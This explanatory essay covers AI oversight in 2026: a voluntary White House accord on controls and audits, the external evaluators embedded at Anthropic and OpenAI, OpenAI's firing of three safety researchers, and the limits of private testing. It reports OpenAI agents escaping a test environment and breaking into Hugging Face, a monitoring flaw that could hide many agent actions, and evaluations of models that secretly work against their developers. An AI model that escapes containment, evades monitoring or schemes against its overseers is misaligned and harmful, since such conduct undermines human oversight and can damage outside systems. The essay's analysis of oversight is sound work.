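Hegseth's ultimatum almost certainly did not cause the revision. The board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic could hardly have written and approved a new framework in the hours after the meeting.

The Pentagon could still have influenced the decision to drop the pledge earlier, because the contract talks had been going on since the autumn. Anthropic had a commercial reason to drop it, because a supplier that might stop training on principle is less attractive to a customer that wants every new model within 30 days.

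There is no evidence that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed were in Anthropic's contracts and usage policy, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy covers when the company may train and release a model. Two days after Anthropic published the new version, Amodei refused Hegseth's demand. If the revision was a concession, it did not settle the dispute.

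The government probably did influence the revision in a more general way. Anthropic told Business Insider that it acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The administration was responsible for much of that lack of regulation. But the administration's policy applied to every developer. Anthropic would have had the same reasons to revise its pledge if it had never sold anything to the military, so the date looks like a coincidence.

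The revision also did not reduce government testing, and in June Anthropic promised the government more access to its models.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer of security failures. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar incidents at other developers became public, and in September Amodei called for slower development. On 29 September he signed the accord with Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

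Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
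2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a monitor fails to detect an agent leaving its test environment. The internal team should find the failure, the outside evaluator should find it if the team doesn't, and the board committee should ask why nobody has fixed it.

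The internal team and the outside evaluator apply a weak standard. Both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A monitor that checks one action in a thousand would pass if the company designed it that way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor.

### "Believe", "should" and "will"

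In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) applied the committee's standards to the accord. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for security risks and can require companies to accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

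The former official objects to the accord's verbs. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. They use "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the companies also wrote that they "are committed to doing this", which most people would understand as a promise. But they did not set a date or explain what would count as keeping that promise.

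The accord does poorly on the four tests:

- **Effective:** The layers could catch real failures, but only if a company sets demanding controls in the first place.
- **Verifiable:** Outsiders can check whether a company has a board committee and an outside evaluator. They cannot easily check whether the company fixed what the evaluator found, because the reports go to the board.
- **Monitorable:** Without deadlines or regular public reports, nobody outside can follow a company's progress.
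- **Enforceable:** A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Better drafting could fix some of this. If the text had read "each company shall admit an independent evaluator by 1 March 2027 and publish its report within 60 days", anyone could have checked on 2 March whether each company had admitted one. Enforcement is harder. The government could refuse contracts to a company that broke its commitment, but this would tie safety oversight to procurement again, and officials in a dispute with a supplier could end up judging whether it had complied.

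The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

### The evaluators Anthropic admitted

Anthropic had promised outside scrutiny before the accord. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Amodei said in September that outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and assess how well aligned its models are.

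Anthropic then announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. They would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for this work itself, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which makes it easier for Faculty to deliver bad news, but Faculty still has a conflict of interest because the company it is testing pays for the work.

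Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own funds. Anthropic said no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It is unclear whether Faculty may publish without Anthropic's permission, or on what terms either side can end the contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The researchers had escorts on site, used OpenAI's devices, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*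 reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines, and with what access | Length | What it may publish |
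|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, using training data, unreleased models and monitoring records | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using versions of the model saved during training and records of its behaviour | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
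| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using selected models and test results | Six weeks, with eight more planned for 2027 | Findings, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power, but it is unclear whether it pays the four a fee. METR took no payment for a separate report on the Hugging Face attack. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

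It is also unclear who can end the agreements early. OpenAI may not need to do so, because an assessor on a four-month or six-week term has to ask permission to continue after it expires.

OpenAI keeps considerable control under its terms with Apollo. It chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information is embarrassing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer, when the evaluators could not disclose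 redactions.

The assessors work under limits that few employees face. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself admitted METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

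OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme only partly fits the third layer. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning, and METR may later test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly. But all four concentrate on alignment, and none focuses mainly on biological or chemical weapons, although the accord names both.

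### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

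Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

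OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company needs to control what information leaves it, and developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors.

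The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI may have fired people for breaking its rules on sharing information, and the information may have gone to safety evaluators. Either way, remaining employees have a reason to give evaluators less information than they ask for. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Apollo's work depends partly on such conversations.

None of this appears to have anything to do with OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

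### Whether private evaluators can replace government testers

Private evaluators are useful in a contract dispute because they are not part of the government. The president's ban on federal use of Claude would not have stopped METR from testing it. Accenture is more exposed because it also works for the US military, so Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have covered it if the ban had been lawful.

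They also have money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times CAISI's annual budget, although it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. OpenAI's assessors can study models during training, while published accounts of government testing mostly describe finished or nearly finished models. CAISI publishes little, so the public may learn more from even a redacted private report.

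Money cannot replace the classified knowledge METR would have needed to write the list of warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. METR's staff could apply for security clearances, but the government grants and withdraws those, so a dispute with the government could still disrupt their work.

The gap is smaller for other dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 on planning laboratory work and on cyberattacks. Private testers can probably do much of this testing well, but they lack the government's intelligence on what hostile states are trying to do.

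Neither METR nor CAISI can block a release. But a government tester like CAISI can warn officials who have legal powers, such as those the Commerce Department used to take Fable 5 off the market. A private evaluator like METR can complain to the company's board or publish what its contract allows. It could also go to the government, but a company that feared this would probably give the evaluator less access.

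Evaluators also have to think about their next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR reduces this pressure by refusing payment, but it still needs the company's permission to evaluate its models again.

Licensing could give private evaluators more authority. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill for civilian-led oversight, would have the government license private organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft it, argues that evaluators without government oversight could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. But an administration in a dispute with a developer could pressure the evaluators it licenses.

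California offers a partial way around that problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. A state licence would not depend on a company's relations with the Pentagon, but California cannot give an evaluator access to federal nuclear secrets. For tests that require those secrets, a developer in a dispute with the federal government would still need a federal agency willing to work with it.
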